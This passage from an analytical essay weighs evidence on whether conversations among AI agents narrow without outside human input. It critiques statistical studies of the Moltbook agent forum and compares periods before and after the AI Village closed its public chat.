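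The researchers describe this result briefly and don't say how many runs they did. The data they loaded into the forum may also have contained posts about consciousness, and the agents could have picked up the theme from those. Repeating the experiment with posts about cooking would have helped test this.

Threads on the real site rarely approach 20 turns. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 94% of comments replied directly to a post, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts about 1% of the time. About 88% of the consciousness material appeared in opening posts, so the subject wasn't usually the last stage of a long conversation.

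Li suspected that human owners had prompted some of the posts and tried to separate those from the rest. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours score 0.1, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 20 hours score 1.4. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li counts the 15% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

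The accounts where viral themes began are only weak evidence that people prompted those themes. The first post about consciousness came from an irregular account, and no viral theme began with a clearly regular one, but Li could classify the originating account for only four of the six themes. If each of those four had begun at a randomly chosen account, there would still be a 51% chance that none was regular. An agent can also post irregularly without any prompting, for example because its owner's computer is often off.

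A security breach then took the site offline. The share of posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% before the breach to 4.0% after it. Li interprets the drop as a sign that the theme depended on human effort, since owners had to log their agents back in. But owners of scheduled agents had to do that too, and Li is inconsistent about which accounts returned first, reporting irregular accounts in one place and scheduled agents in another. The mix of users also changed, with more advertising and technical posts and far less small talk. This shift could have lowered the share of posts about consciousness even if the agents that often wrote about it behaved as before.

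Another result is more directly relevant to missing input. If owners' prompts bring in new material, human-influenced accounts should write more varied posts. Their posts were only slightly more varied, with a diversity score of 0.991 compared with 0.982 for the regular accounts, which apparently ran by themselves. Both scores are close to the maximum, so even the regular accounts were hardly repetitive.

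Li also reports that human influence fades within about two replies, based on average word counts. These fell from 119 to 16 in threads that human-influenced accounts had started and from 67 to 38 in the others. Replies are shorter than posts on most forums, so the drop is little evidence of how long a conversation stays on a subject that a human introduced.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for convergence across the whole site. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and found that the daily averages soon became almost identical. But individual posts stayed far apart in meaning, and new phrases kept replacing old ones.

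The nearly identical averages are weak evidence of convergence by themselves. If any two posts have a similarity of only 0.05, the formula used earlier for intervals of many messages gives a similarity of 0.998 between the averages of two days with 10,000 posts each. The distance between individual posts is better evidence, and it shows no narrowing of the site as a whole. That fits a network whose members have different models, instructions and owners, but it can't show what two isolated copies of one model would do.

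Whether the feed counts as outside input depends on whether the boundary is drawn around one agent or the whole network. Nearly everything in the feed is outside input to a single agent, because the agent didn't write it. Within the network, posts that agents read from each other are internal, and outside input comes only from owners, websites and the agents' other work. By the definition used so far, a feed that models wrote by themselves would not count as outside input.

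The feed seems to have had little effect on the agents that read it. Li and colleagues found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and attribute the direction of their posts to the underlying model or its initial prompt. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted toward whatever attracted upvotes. If that is right, the feed could narrow what agents write by rewarding similar posts. Much of what they wrote was repetitive in any case. One analysis that Li and colleagues cite found that about a third of messages were copies of viral templates. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li and colleagues collected.

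### Closing the public chat

The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and each have a computer with internet access. From April to August 2025, viewers could message the agents. The organisers then closed the chat to the public, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. If human messages had been keeping the conversation varied, it should have narrowed afterwards.

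The weeks when the agents had no assigned goal are the most useful evidence on convergence, and they show no obvious narrowing in what the agents did. In May 2025, the agents wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction epic about reality-weaving and "fertile voids", then planned an event for 100 people (AI Digest, *Holiday*). During the next such break, in July, they repaired their online T-shirt shops and played a cyberpunk role-playing game (AI Digest, *Holiday*, 2025). AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes the agents' projects after the chat closed as "wildly diverse", including generative art, news digests and bots that used NASA material. The science-fiction epic, which was the episode closest to spiritual bliss, came while people could still write to the agents.

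That comparison is very rough. A Claude model wrote at least some of the summaries, which carry a warning that they might contain mistakes. A summary of a week also tends to cover its most colourful events. The organisers added new models as they came out, and the Village grew from four agents to more than 15. Binksmith says that the early agents needed human help to make progress, so a later group might have found more to do simply because its members were more capable.

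The agents received instructions even in the free weeks. In December 2025, the opening message included an instruction to choose something entirely new (AI Digest, 2025). The February 2026 opening message announced special events, including the retirement of one of the agents (AI Digest, 2026). A request for something new could produce variety whether or not the public could write in.

Closing the chat removed one way for the public to reach the agents, but most other sources of outside text remained. The agents could still browse the web and receive email, and the organisers usually sent a message to start each goal and up to four more during the week. Binksmith notes that the agents often don't read their email or act on it.

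The organisers have released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could compare the weeks just before the closure with the weeks just after it, since the models in use were most similar then. They could also compare stretches with and without human messages while the chat was open. But viewers often wrote in to help agents that were stuck, so human messages would tend to appear where the agents were already repeating themselves. A simple count could therefore make those messages look like the cause of repetition that began before they were sent.
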